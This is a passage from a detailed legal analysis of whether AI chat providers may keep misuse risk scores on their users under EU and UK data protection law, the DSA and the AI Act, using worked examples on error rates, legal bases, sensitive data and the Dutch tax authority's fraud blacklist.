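Small tests also cannot show that a filter rarely flags harmless users. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a suspicion score for users who try to copy a model by questioning it. In its simulations of several kinds of heavy but legitimate user, none triggered the alarm at a threshold of 0.6. The most demanding, a student cramming for an exam, came close, with a 95th-percentile score of 0.57. Even if a filter makes no mistake in 500 harmless sessions, its true error rate could be as high as 0.6%, which for the invented provider would mean wrongly flagging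 60,000 users. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 harmless test cases without an error.

### Who receives the wrong flags

Security staff are clearly at risk of being wrongly flagged, because much of their work uses the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned in 2026 that the company's systems might mistake security professionals and other developers for misusers and send their requests to a less capable model. OpenAI planned to move most checks from the account level to the request level. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a blog post by Vaughan (2026), describes users of OpenAI's coding tool who saw a warning about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" while checking how a program stores its passwords or assessing a known weakness. Such complaints don't provide an error rate, but they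 are consistent with one person repeatedly receiving the same wrong flag.

Language could have a similar effect. A filter trained mostly on standard English may misread slang or a dialect, and people who write that way do so in every request. The provider will not notice the problem from an overall error rate. Suppose 5% of the invented provider's harmless users belong to a group in which the filter wrongly flags one person in 20, while the rate for all harmless users is still 1%. The group then receives a quarter of the wrong first flags. Under a two-flag rule, its members make up about two-thirds of the wrongly selected users, even if each person's errors are independent. Requiring repeated flags therefore protects most users, but a small group receives more of the remaining mistakes.

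Errors matter legally because the ICO considers profiling less likely to be fair if it consistently misjudges people or leads to unjust discrimination. The provider should measure errors separately for the languages and occupations it can test, preferably with sample conversations, so that it does not have to collect each user's dialect or job.

### When a prediction is inaccurate data

Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, whether data are inaccurate depends partly on "the purposes for which they are processed" (UK version, quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft). This rule is hard to apply to a risk score because the score is a statement about probability.

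The ICO's *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information* distinguishes the accuracy of the data from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system guesses correctly. A violation record states as fact that a user broke the rules, so the provider must correct or erase it if the user shows otherwise. A prediction does not have to be right every time, but the provider should record it as a "statistically informed guess" so that nobody mistakes it for a fact.

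This means that if Ines is a security trainer, "score 0.93 on 4 March" can still be accurate, but "fraudster" would be inaccurate. The score would be inaccurate if someone else had sent the requests with her stolen password, or if the system had counted one request twice. PANELFIT's *Ensuring accuracy of personal data* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, wants accuracy at every stage of profiling, from collecting the data to applying the profile to a person.

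The case is harder when the inputs and the calculation are correct but the provider later learns that Ines was hired to run the exercise. The old score is still an accurate record of what the system calculated, but it is meant to guide current decisions about her, and it is now misleading for that purpose. The safer reading of Article 5(1)(d) is that the provider must recalculate or remove the score.

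A useful label would give the score's date, the filter's version and the measured precision at that score. In the case of correlated errors, it could read, "Estimate. About 1 in 13 accounts with this score are misused." A colleague who sees that label is less likely to treat the account holder as a proven offender than one who sees "high risk".

Labelling a poor estimate does not make it good enough, however. The ICO treats statistical accuracy as part of fairness and requires a tool to be accurate enough for its purpose. In its examples, a tool that identifies ten accounts as bots has 90% precision if nine of them are bots, and a tool that finds seven of the ten bots on a service has 70% recall. The ICO sets no minimum for either measure. The right balance between them depends on how severe the harm is, what the provider does to flagged users and how that affects them.

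The hypothetical provider can therefore use different thresholds for different responses. A precision of 7.5% could justify a closer automated check but would be very hard to defend as the basis for a ban. OpenAI already varies its response, from additional monitoring to tighter blocking to suspension, and calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. The provider should also remeasure its precision whenever it changes its rules. Ding and colleagues found that the F1 of existing filters fell by up to 19.2% when the definition of harmful content became stricter or looser.

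### Bans that nobody contests

The share of bans that survive appeal can overstate precision when few wrongly banned users appeal. Suppose the invented provider bans all 10,809 accounts that its two-flag rule selects when one error in ten repeats. Of these, 9,999 belong to harmless users. If 3% of those users appeal and all of them win, the provider reverses 300 bans. More than 97% of its bans stand, although only 7.5% were correct.

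People may not appeal a ban because they would rather open another account or switch to a competitor, or because they can't explain a client's confidential work. Sometimes waiting is easier, since certain limits on access under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* last seven days unless the customer asks for them to end sooner. An unchallenged ban is therefore weak evidence of misuse. If the provider uses such bans as examples of misuse when it trains its next filter, the filter will learn from the mistaken ones to flag more innocent users.

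Measuring statistical accuracy requires correctly labelled cases, which are hard to get for misuse. The ICO's *Annex* on age checks describes how platforms that estimate users' ages can compare some results with outside records, including data from credit reference agencies. There are no comparable records of who was planning a fraud, so the provider has to create its own labels, for instance by having reviewers examine a random sample of flagged accounts without seeing the scores. A sample of about 400 accounts would give the precision to within five percentage points, if the reviewers judge correctly.

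Recall is harder to measure, because the misusers a filter misses are among nearly 10 million other people. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would probably contain none of them. The provider can instead plant test cases, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it sent two days of traffic from hired attackers through its enforcement process. The system queued every active attacker for human review, and staff banned them all. Since everyone in the test was attacking, no ban could be wrongful. A fuller test would also include people playing nurses and security trainers, and count how many of them the provider bans.

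## Choosing a legal basis for scoring users

A provider may not score anyone without a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, however carefully it sets its threshold. The article lists six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The UK has since added a seventh, recognised legitimate interests. A basis justifies using data only for a particular purpose. The invented provider may store Ines's conversations because she wants to reread them, but it needs a separate justification for searching them for signs of fraud.

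The choice of legal basis affects what users can do about a score. They can withdraw consent at any time, and they can object to processing based on legitimate interests. They have no right to object if the provider validly relies on a contract or a legal obligation.

Most providers will end up relying on legitimate interests as their legal basis. An undated version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* uses contract as the basis for providing the service, but lists "detecting, preventing and enforcing violations of our terms" among the company's legitimate interests.

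### Why consent and contract rarely work

Consent must be freely given, and the ICO doubts that it can be for safety profiling, because services are unlikely to give users a real choice. If the hypothetical provider did offer one, its 1,000 misusers could refuse to be profiled. If it instead required consent to use the assistant, that consent would hardly be freely given.

One exception concerns information read from a user's device. A provider might link accounts by recognising a device from its settings, which is called "fingerprinting". Under the UK's rules on cookies and similar techniques, the provider needs consent for this unless the technique is strictly necessary for the service. If it needs consent to collect the data, the ICO expects it to rely on consent for the later analysis too. Detection that depends on consent is unreliable because the people it is meant to find can refuse.

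A provider would have difficulty relying on contract as its legal basis for scoring users. It could argue that its terms forbid misuse and that it cannot enforce them without monitoring. But the EU Court of Justice set a stricter test in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), a case about Facebook combining its users' data with data from other websites and apps. The court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. It is not enough that the terms mention the processing or that it is useful. Scoring Ines would be hard to justify under this test because she signed up for answers, which the assistant can give her without scoring her.

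The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had taken a similar view in its guidelines 2/2019 on contracts for online services. It considered that monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud would probably go beyond what a contract needs. The ICO is somewhat more generous and accepts that contract might cover a profiling tool that is integral to the core service and proportionate. A marketplace that promises its customers fraud-checked sellers might meet that test, but a general chat assistant probably would not. Even the ICO expects legitimate interests or legal obligation to be more suitable. (Contract also appears in the rules on automated decisions, as an exception with its own conditions.)

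The vital interests basis generally covers only matters of life and death. It might justify an urgent response to a user who describes a poisoning in progress, but not the routine scoring of 10 million accounts. The public task basis requires official authority or a task laid down by law, and a private AI company normally has neither.

### Which interests count

A legitimate interest is usually easier to show than necessity or a favourable balance, the other two conditions for relying on this legal basis. In *KNLTB* (C-621/22, 2024), the Dutch tennis association had passed its members' details to sponsors for money. The Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can qualify as long as it is lawful, rejecting the Dutch data protection authority's argument that the law must recognise the interest. The invented provider can therefore count its own interest in avoiding lawsuits and lost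 customers, as well as the interests of people who might receive a phishing email.

The EDPB's guidelines 1/2024 on legitimate interests, issued for consultation in October 2024, require the interest to be clearly described, real and present. "Safety" would be too vague, while "finding users who prepare phishing attacks over several sessions" is specific enough to test.

The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, also help. Under Recital 47, processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud counts as a legitimate interest. Dumont and Pateraki (2022), in *Use of artificial intelligence in e-commerce fraud detection and prevention*, apply this to services that give online purchases a fraud rating. Such a rating is similar to a user risk score, but it is used to decide one transaction, while a running score covers a person's conversations over time. Dumont and Pateraki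 also want the company to clarify its legal basis for training its fraud model on the same data. The hypothetical provider would have to do the same before training its next filter on flagged conversations.

Recital 49 covers network and information security, including measures against malicious code and attacks that overload a system. It supports searching for stolen API keys or attacks on the provider's own servers. It helps less in Ines's case because any phishing would target another company. In *Meta*, the court accepted network security as a possible legitimate interest but still wanted the national court to check whether Facebook needed data from outside its own service for that purpose. A provider that buys outside data to link accounts should expect the same question.

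Describing the interest as fighting crime in general is riskier. Meta had also claimed an interest in sharing information with the police to prevent, detect and prosecute crime. The court held that a private company cannot, in principle, rely on this as a legitimate interest, because it is unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. The provider should therefore define its interest as keeping its own service from causing harm, which is closely related to its business even when the harm would also be a crime.

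The EDPB has approved a similar interest for companies that voluntarily look for illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. The consultation version of its *Guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) calls legitimate interests the most suitable basis and treats protecting a service's users from such content as clearly legitimate, particularly where the content can reach the public. A chat assistant differs in that its answers normally go to one person, and the likely victims are often people who don't use it. But Article 6(1)(f) expressly includes the interests of third parties, so this difference should not rule out legitimate interests as a basis.

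### Whether the score is necessary

In *Meta*, the court asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by means that restrict people's rights less. Under this test, the provider doesn't have to adopt a less restrictive method that works much worse.

Applying this test in *KNLTB*, the court suggested that the tennis association could have asked its members before passing on their details. That would have protected the members and still allowed the association to deal with sponsors. Asking users for permission to score them would not work in the same way, because misusers would refuse. The provider has to consider alternatives such as a better filter or storing less data about users.

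In the earlier example, account-level monitoring found 200 misused accounts that a filter had missed. Suppose the provider then tests a narrower design that starts scoring an account only after the filter has registered a weak warning sign. This design scores 300,000 accounts and finds 180 of the 200. Scoring everyone would find the other 20 misused accounts, but it would mean scoring 9.7 million more people, or 485,000 for each additional case.

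The provider could argue that the narrower design is not "just as effective" because it misses 20 cases. If those cases are serious enough, the wider design may pass the necessity test, though a regulator might answer that the difference is too small to matter. Even if the provider's argument succeeds, the additional 9.7 million people scored will count against it in the balancing test.

### Balancing the interest against users' rights

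The court decided against Meta's advertising mainly at this stage. It held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent. It also noted that processing on such a scale can make people feel that their private lives are constantly watched. A history of conversations with a chat assistant can be at least as intimate as the data Meta processed. But preventing fraud against third parties is a much stronger reason for processing data than selling advertisements. The judgment therefore doesn't rule out misuse scores, but makes it harder to defend scoring everyone on everything they write.

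In one ICO example, a video game company wants to use software to find and ban bots, which are program-run accounts that send players phishing scams. The software looks at how many friend requests an account sends, how it plays and whether other users have blocked it. Reports from players are slower and less accurate than the software. The company tells users about the software, uses it only in the areas where bots cause harm, and adds human review and appeals. The ICO concludes that the company has a compelling justification and that the balance of interests favours it.

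The invented provider could copy most of these safeguards, but its scoring would be harder to justify. A conversation about debt or divorce reveals much more about a person than the number of friend requests. Misuse is also harder to tell apart from legitimate use, because a security trainer and a fraudster may write the same request, whereas a bot behaves differently from most players.

The two regulators differ in emphasis on what users can be assumed to expect. In the ICO's example, telling users about the software makes them more likely to expect it. The EDPB's draft on legitimate interests says that a privacy notice is not enough by itself to create a reasonable expectation. A provider with users in both the UK and the EU should explain the scoring where people will notice it, such as at registration, but should not assume that this explanation is enough to create a reasonable expectation.

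Under the EDPB's draft, measures that the GDPR already requires also do not count in the controller's favor in the balancing test, so securing the score against theft would not help. Limiting scores to the most capable models might help, as might warning users and letting them explain before a suspension.

The provider should weigh each use of the score separately, because the balance may favour a closer automated check but not a ban. It must also take extra care with children and consider people other than the user, such as the finance staff whose names Ines pasted in.

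In the UK, the provider can record the three-part test in its impact assessment, which the ICO accepts in place of a separate document.

### When a user objects

Under Article 21, Ines can object to the scoring for reasons specific to her situation. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Anthropic repeats this rule in its policy and explicitly applies it to profiling.

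A compelling ground has to be stronger than a legitimate one, so the assessment that justified scoring users in general is not a sufficient answer to Ines. Guidelines on profiling that EU regulators adopted in 2018 suggest that a controller has a better case if the profiling benefits society at large and not just its own business, for example by predicting the spread of contagious diseases. Preventing serious fraud or attacks fits that description better than enforcing a minor house rule.

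If Ines produces her contract with the client, the provider would struggle to justify counting her training exercises against her. It could stop scoring those requests and still check each one separately. The provider could more easily refuse to stop scoring if reviewers had confirmed three serious breaches by the same account, because it would then have evidence about that person.

The hardest case is a user with no flags who objects to being scored because she discusses her illness with the assistant. The provider will reply that if anyone could opt out, people who misuse the assistant would do so first. This is a good argument, but if it always succeeded, the right to object would have no effect on this kind of profiling. The provider might reasonably compromise by leaving her health conversations out of the score while still counting flags for weapons or malware.

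While the provider considers an objection, the user can demand under Article 18 that it restrict its use of the data. The provider may still store the score but may use it only for a few purposes, such as protecting another person's rights, so it could still act on evidence of an imminent fraud. If the objection succeeds, the user can have the score erased. The provider normally has one month to respond. It must tell users about the right to object clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

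### Whether the Digital Services Act requires user records

If a law required the provider to score its users, the provider would not need to balance its interest against theirs, and users would have no right to object to the scoring. According to the EDPB, such a law must be clear, precise and foreseeable, and must limit the processing to what is strictly necessary.

Article 23 of the DSA comes closest to requiring a history of each user. It requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. The wording is mandatory, although the EDPB describes the article as allowing suspensions. A platform has to count offences to identify frequent offenders, so it needs a violation record. It does not need a risk score, because the article concerns content that someone has already provided and requires a decision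 on each case. The article does not cover breaches of a platform's own rules that are not illegal.

Most chat assistants fall outside it too, because an online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and a private conversation reaches nobody else. A button for publishing a conversation might change that, but the DSA excludes features that are minor and purely ancillary. A public gallery where users post images they have made would be more likely to qualify.

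ChatGPT's new status does not bring it under Article 23 either. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, not a platform (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. This duty may well lead it to look for misuse but does not specify a record of each user. The invented provider, with 10 million accounts, is too small to be designated.

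Article 8 of the DSA forbids any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. Under Recital 56, which the EDPB highlights, the DSA gives hosting services no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. It is debatable whether a chat assistant that stores conversations is a hosting service, but the DSA does not create the missing obligation in either case.

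Companies may still investigate voluntarily. The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advised them to avoid processing any personal data "insofar as possible". After receiving 33 responses, more than half of them from businesses and their associations, the board amended that part of the text to acknowledge that detection often requires personal data. The EDPB (2026) reports that it also added a paragraph on the legal basis for voluntary investigations. It adopted the final text on 17 September 2026.

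### The AI Act and the Online Safety Act

The EU's AI Act is more likely to apply to the company behind a chat assistant. Its Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that only builds an app on someone else's model does not normally have these duties.

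Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the act. Its examples of safety measures include monitoring or filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users at first. Neither the act nor the code prescribes a risk score for each user. A developer that has to report a serious incident will need records of that incident, but this hardly justifies keeping files on users who weren't involved.

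The AI Act can still strengthen the case for legitimate interests. Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that the EU's digital laws leave Article 6 in force but affect how it applies. In his view, judging whether an interest is legitimate requires considering the legal standards for the activity, and people's reasonable expectations depend partly on what the law requires of companies. A developer with a duty to reduce the risk of biological attacks can therefore give considerable weight to its interest in reducing that risk, but it would still have to show that it needs to remember users for this purpose.

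The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, mainly covers search services and services where users encounter each other's content. An assistant that talks to one person at a time and has no search function generally falls outside these categories, but one that searches the web or lets users share their own chatbots may fall within them. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, so a provider should check the current law before assuming it is exempt.

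The ICO interprets legal obligation fairly broadly for services within the act. No law has to require the particular processing, as long as the provider's overall purpose is to comply with a specific duty. The basis will probably also cover measures that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, recommends in its codes. But it does not cover processing that goes beyond what the act requires or uses more personal data than the provider reasonably needs to comply. A provider could therefore rely on legal obligation to look for illegal content, but would need to rely on legitimate interests to enforce the rest of its usage rules.

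### The UK's recognised legitimate interests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a seventh legal basis, Article 6(1)(ea), to the UK GDPR. Companies no longer have to weigh their interests against people's rights for a short list of purposes, including national security, emergencies, safeguarding vulnerable people, and detecting, investigating or preventing crime. A private company in the UK can therefore rely directly on crime prevention, something the Court of Justice in principle refused to let Meta do.

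This basis is attractive for a misuse score, but it has four limits. The processing must still be necessary, so the provider still has to compare the score with a filter or a smaller memory. The basis covers crime, but not lawful conduct that breaks the provider's rules. Users keep their right to object. And a company may not make a significant decision solely by automated means if the processing for it relies even partly on this basis. The automatic suspension of Ines at a score of 0.9 could break that last rule if the suspension counts as significant.

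The ICO's guidance on profiling tools still lists only six bases and gives no advice on using the seventh basis for risk scores. A provider with users in France and the UK has to do the full balancing test for its French users anyway. It would gain little by skipping the test for its UK users, and would have to keep two sets of rules for automated suspensions separate.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

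The best-known European decision on an AI company's legal basis concerned model training rather than misuse prevention. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Italian data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the authority found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also found failures in transparency, the reporting of a data breach and age checks.

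A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. About a day later, before the court's reasons were public, the Cross-Border Data Forum asked in *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) whether the judge had rejected the findings or only the size of the fine. The reasons became public in May and showed that the judge had done neither. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which was about jurisdiction.

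Under the GDPR, a company with its main establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority for its cross-border processing. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian authority was still working on its case. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to the Irish one. The judgment therefore does not decide whether any legal basis for training is valid, let alone one for scoring users.

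The Italian finding has no legal force since its annulment, but it is still a practical warning. The authority objected that OpenAI had not identified its legal basis before it started processing personal data. The invented provider can avoid that objection by completing and dating its three-part test before it calculates the first score. If it has no establishment in the EU, it will have no lead authority, so it should also be ready to show the test to the authority of any member state where it has users.

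## Handling sensitive data and suspicion of crime

Even with a legitimate interest, the provider must also satisfy Article 9 to use special category data from a conversation, and Article 10 to use criminal offence data. A chat assistant collects a great deal of special category data, and scoring users for misuse can create more of it, along with suspicions of crime.

People tell assistants about illness, faith, sex and despair, and such conversations are far more common than serious misuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the hypothetical provider would have up to 15,000 such users in a week, compared with 1,000 accounts engaged in serious misuse. A filter for violence has to scan these conversations and will probably flag some.

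The labels that the system stores can also be sensitive. "Possible self-harm" is information about a user's health, "Islamist extremism" is information about religion and politics, and "suspected weapons planning" is an allegation of a crime.

### When an inference counts as special category data

Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. It clearly covers a user's statement that "I have bipolar disorder". It is less clear whether it covers a conversation that never states the diagnosis but would let someone infer it.

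The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such deductions in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The court held that data are special category data even if they disclose sexual orientation only indirectly. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but "concerning" sex life or health, and the court rejected the reading that "concerning" requires a more direct link, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal".

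In *Meta*, Facebook linked visits to other websites and apps to its users' accounts, which is closer to misuse scoring. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is incorrect or the company did not want it. A single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under Article 9 if the company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point. Stored conversations fit this description well.

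In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the court applied the same approach in 2024 to online orders for non-prescription medicines. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had wanted to exclude purely hypothetical conclusions, since the buyer might be shopping for someone else. The court disagreed. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* concludes that even apparently standard processing may now involve sensitive data. Asking a chat assistant about a medicine usually reveals at least as much as ordering it.

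The ICO gives more weight to intention. It treats an inference as special category data if the organisation intends to draw it or to treat people differently because of it, whether or not the inference is correct. A moderator who could infer a user's religion from their activity, but doesn't try to and doesn't act on it, is probably not processing special category data.

Suppose a user asks the invented provider's assistant whether lithium is safe with alcohol. Under the CJEU's approach, the stored question is probably health data, because lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder. Under the ICO's approach, it probably isn't, unless the provider tries to identify ill users or treats them differently. If the user states the diagnosis outright, the message is health data under both approaches, because the ICO's also covers sensitive content that a tool analyses only incidentally. The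 ICO advises services that are unsure what their users' content contains to identify an exception anyway. UK courts may take the CJEU's recent rulings into account but don't have to follow them.

The CJEU's approach protects people better if data leak or a company changes its plans, since the lithium question reveals just as much whatever the provider intended. But the approach is so broad that almost any store of free text falls under a prohibition. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on *Lindenapotheke*, argues that the stronger protection may have unintended consequences for companies' use of data. The ICO's approach is easier to apply, but it depends on a company's intentions, which outsiders can hardly check.

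In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU applied the Article 9 prohibition to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. The invented provider's conduct is closer to Facebook's, even though it could argue that, like a search engine, it cannot know what a text contains before its system processes it. The provider chooses to link conversations to an account and evaluate the user.

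### The exceptions in Article 9

Article 9 has ten exceptions. Five of them might be relevant to a misuse score, but each has a serious weakness.

| Exception | What it might cover | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Answering a user's question about their own illness | Misusers can refuse, and a user cannot consent for a sick friend |
| Vital interests | An emergency involving an unconscious person | It applies only if the person is unable to consent |
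| Data the person has manifestly made public | A conversation the user published for everyone | Ordinary chats are private |
| Legal claims | Evidence in a dispute about a ban | It hardly justifies monitoring everyone in case a dispute arises |
| Substantial public interest | Preventing serious crime | It needs a basis in EU or national law |

The others concern employment and social security, non-profit bodies, health care, public health, and research or archives. They do not fit the routine scoring of users.

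Using a "share" button would usually not make a conversation public in the legal sense. In *Meta*, the CJEU required a clear choice, made with full knowledge of the settings, to open the data to an unlimited number of people. Sending a link to two colleagues is not such a choice. The exception for public data also covers only data about the person who published them, so a user who posts a conversation about a brother's addiction doesn't lift the protection of the brother's data.

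The most promising exception is substantial public interest. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lists 23 conditions for using it, and the ICO considers three of them potentially relevant to safety profiling: preventing or detecting unlawful acts, meeting regulatory requirements, and safeguarding children and people at risk. To rely on the unlawful acts condition, a provider must show that it needs the data to prevent or detect such acts, that asking for consent would defeat that purpose, and that there is a substantial public interest. The provider usually also needs a written policy on how it protects and deletes the data. The condition could support looking for fraud or weapons planning, but not enforcing a provider's own rule against lawful erotica.

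In the EU, the provider needs a suitable law to rely on, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act is clearly one. The AI Act permits some use of special category data to detect and correct bias, which is a different purpose. Germany has a general provision that private organisations can use when a substantial public interest makes the processing urgently necessary, but such a general provision probably would not support the routine scoring of millions of conversations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI, but it is not yet law.

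On a strict reading of *Meta*, a provider in the EU may have no secure exception for scoring conversations that reveal illness or belief. It can reduce the problem by excluding such conversations from account-level monitoring unless they contain a separate sign of serious misuse. This would limit the use of sensitive data but not eliminate it, because a filter would still have to process the conversations to recognise them. The provider should also keep signs of despair out of the misuse score, since talking about suicide may indicate that a user needs help but is not evidence of fraud. If sensitive data influence a solely automated decision, further restrictions apply.

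### Whether a private suspicion is criminal offence data

Article 10 allows the use of data on "criminal convictions and offences" only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. A private AI company is not an official authority, so it needs an authorising law. But it must first determine whether "suspected weapons planning" counts as criminal offence data.

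The CJEU read Article 10 broadly in *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19, 2021). Latvia's road safety authority disclosed drivers' penalty points to anyone who asked. Latvian law classed the traffic violations as administrative, but the court held that the points were criminal offence data. "Offence" has a single EU-wide meaning, which depends on the nature of the offence, the severity of the possible penalty and how national law classifies the conduct. The court said that Article 10 gives such data extra protection because the data can stigmatise people. It held that the GDPR does not allow the authority to release penalty points to people without a specific interest in them.

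That judgment concerned penalties that an authority had already imposed, so it doesn't settle the status of a company's own suspicion. *GC and Others* is somewhat closer, because the court held that information about a criminal investigation or trial falls under the special rules even if the proceedings never established that the person committed the offence. But that ruling still concerned proceedings opened by a public authority.

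The argument for applying Article 10 to private suspicions is that they can stigmatise someone as badly as official ones, without a court ever testing them. The argument against is that Article 10 would then cover every guess a shopkeeper makes about a thief, and businesses could hardly protect themselves without specific legislation. Article 10 is more likely to apply the more definite the allegation and the more specific the crime. A label such as "about 1 in 13 accounts with this score are misused" is therefore less likely to fall under it than "suspected weapons planning". Replacing the second label with "rule 4" would not help if everyone who sees the record knows that rule 4 is about weapons.

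National laws answer the question differently:

- In the UK, the Data Protection Act expressly includes the alleged commission of an offence, so "suspected weapons planning" is almost certainly criminal offence data. The condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts is available here too, and for this kind of data the provider does not have to show a substantial public interest.
- Dutch law also covers suspicions if they are reasonably well founded. A company may record offences against itself or its staff, including ones it has factual grounds to expect. That could cover an attack on the provider's servers, but not a phishing email to another company.
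- French law lets companies process such data to prepare and pursue legal action as a victim, for no longer than that purpose strictly requires. This, too, is of little use against fraud that targets someone else.
- Irish law is more generous. It permits processing that is necessary and proportionate to prevent injury to a person or damage to property, which could cover a credible weapons plan.

A provider with users across Europe therefore cannot rely on the UK condition everywhere. It could apply the strictest country's rule to all users, or store only confirmed breaches of its own rules in countries where it has no authority to record a suspected crime. Whether it may report a suspicion to the police is a separate question.

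### The Dutch tax authority's blacklist

The Dutch tax authority ran a list of fraud suspicions called the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening (FSV), or Fraud Signalling Provision, from 2013 until February 2020. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes it as a system for recording and assessing signs of fraud. The information came from the tax authority's own systems, other public bodies and third parties.

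More than 270,000 people were on the list. A sign of fraud was enough to add someone, even without proof. The tax authority had also told staff to consider people's nationality and appearance when judging the risk of fraud. An inquiry by the accounting firm PwC found that officials had looked more closely at donations to mosques. Such a donation is a sign of religious belief, which Article 9 protects.

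Many people did not know they were on the list, so they could not correct it. Officials consulted it when handling requests, which meant that a suspicion about one tax return could affect later decisions. Some people on the list could not get a payment plan for their tax debts or take part in debt restructuring.

In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for six violations, its largest fine up to then. The total included €1 million for having no legal basis for the list, €750,000 for not defining its purpose in advance, and €750,000 for the incorrect and outdated information in it. The regulator also imposed €500,000 for inadequate security, €250,000 for excessive storage, and €450,000 for waiting more than a year before asking the internal data protection officer for advice on the impact assessment.

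The dispute over compensation continued after the fine. In a letter, the finance ministry told one person on the list that they would receive no money. According to FPF, the Dutch Council of State held that the letter was a decision a court could review.

The case does not transfer directly to a private company, because a tax authority needs a basis in public law and has far more power over people than a chat assistant does. But none of the six violations depended on the data being sensitive, so a provider that solves every problem under Articles 9 and 10 could still commit most of them. The harm also did not require machine learning. A violation record could have similar effects if staff added unproven suspicions to it, never removed them and used them for other decisions.

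### The AI Act's ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One ban concerns AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such scoring is illegal if it leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

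The invented provider's running score meets the first part of this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count numbers, rankings and labels as scores, and they count using a service as social behaviour. They also class an extra inspection as unfavourable treatment, even if it causes no particular harm. A provider can't avoid the ban by adding a human reviewer if the AI's output remains important enough in the decision.

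Whether the score is legal therefore depends mainly on how the provider uses it. The guidelines expressly permit online platforms to profile users for safety if the data are relevant and the consequences are not disproportionate to the user's misbehaviour. Suspending someone for a week after they repeatedly asked for working malware should pass this test. Permanent bans under the two-flag rule might fail it, because only 7.5% of the users selected in the example with repeated errors had misbehaved seriously.

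Genicot argues in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) that the same score can be lawful in one use and prohibited in another. In his view, the ban was drafted broadly enough to protect people against disproportionate uses of ordinary scores, as well as against a state system like the one China announced in 2014. The Commission's guidelines are largely consistent with this view, but they are not fully independent support because Genicot had shared a draft with the team that wrote them, and he notes that they reproduce some of his statements.

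The ban has applied since February 2025, and FPF found no announced enforcement of it. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and authoritative interpretation rests with the CJEU (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). A company that builds its scoring on another developer's model should also check that developer's terms. In *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI tells customers not to use its services for prohibited social scoring or crime prediction.

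### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

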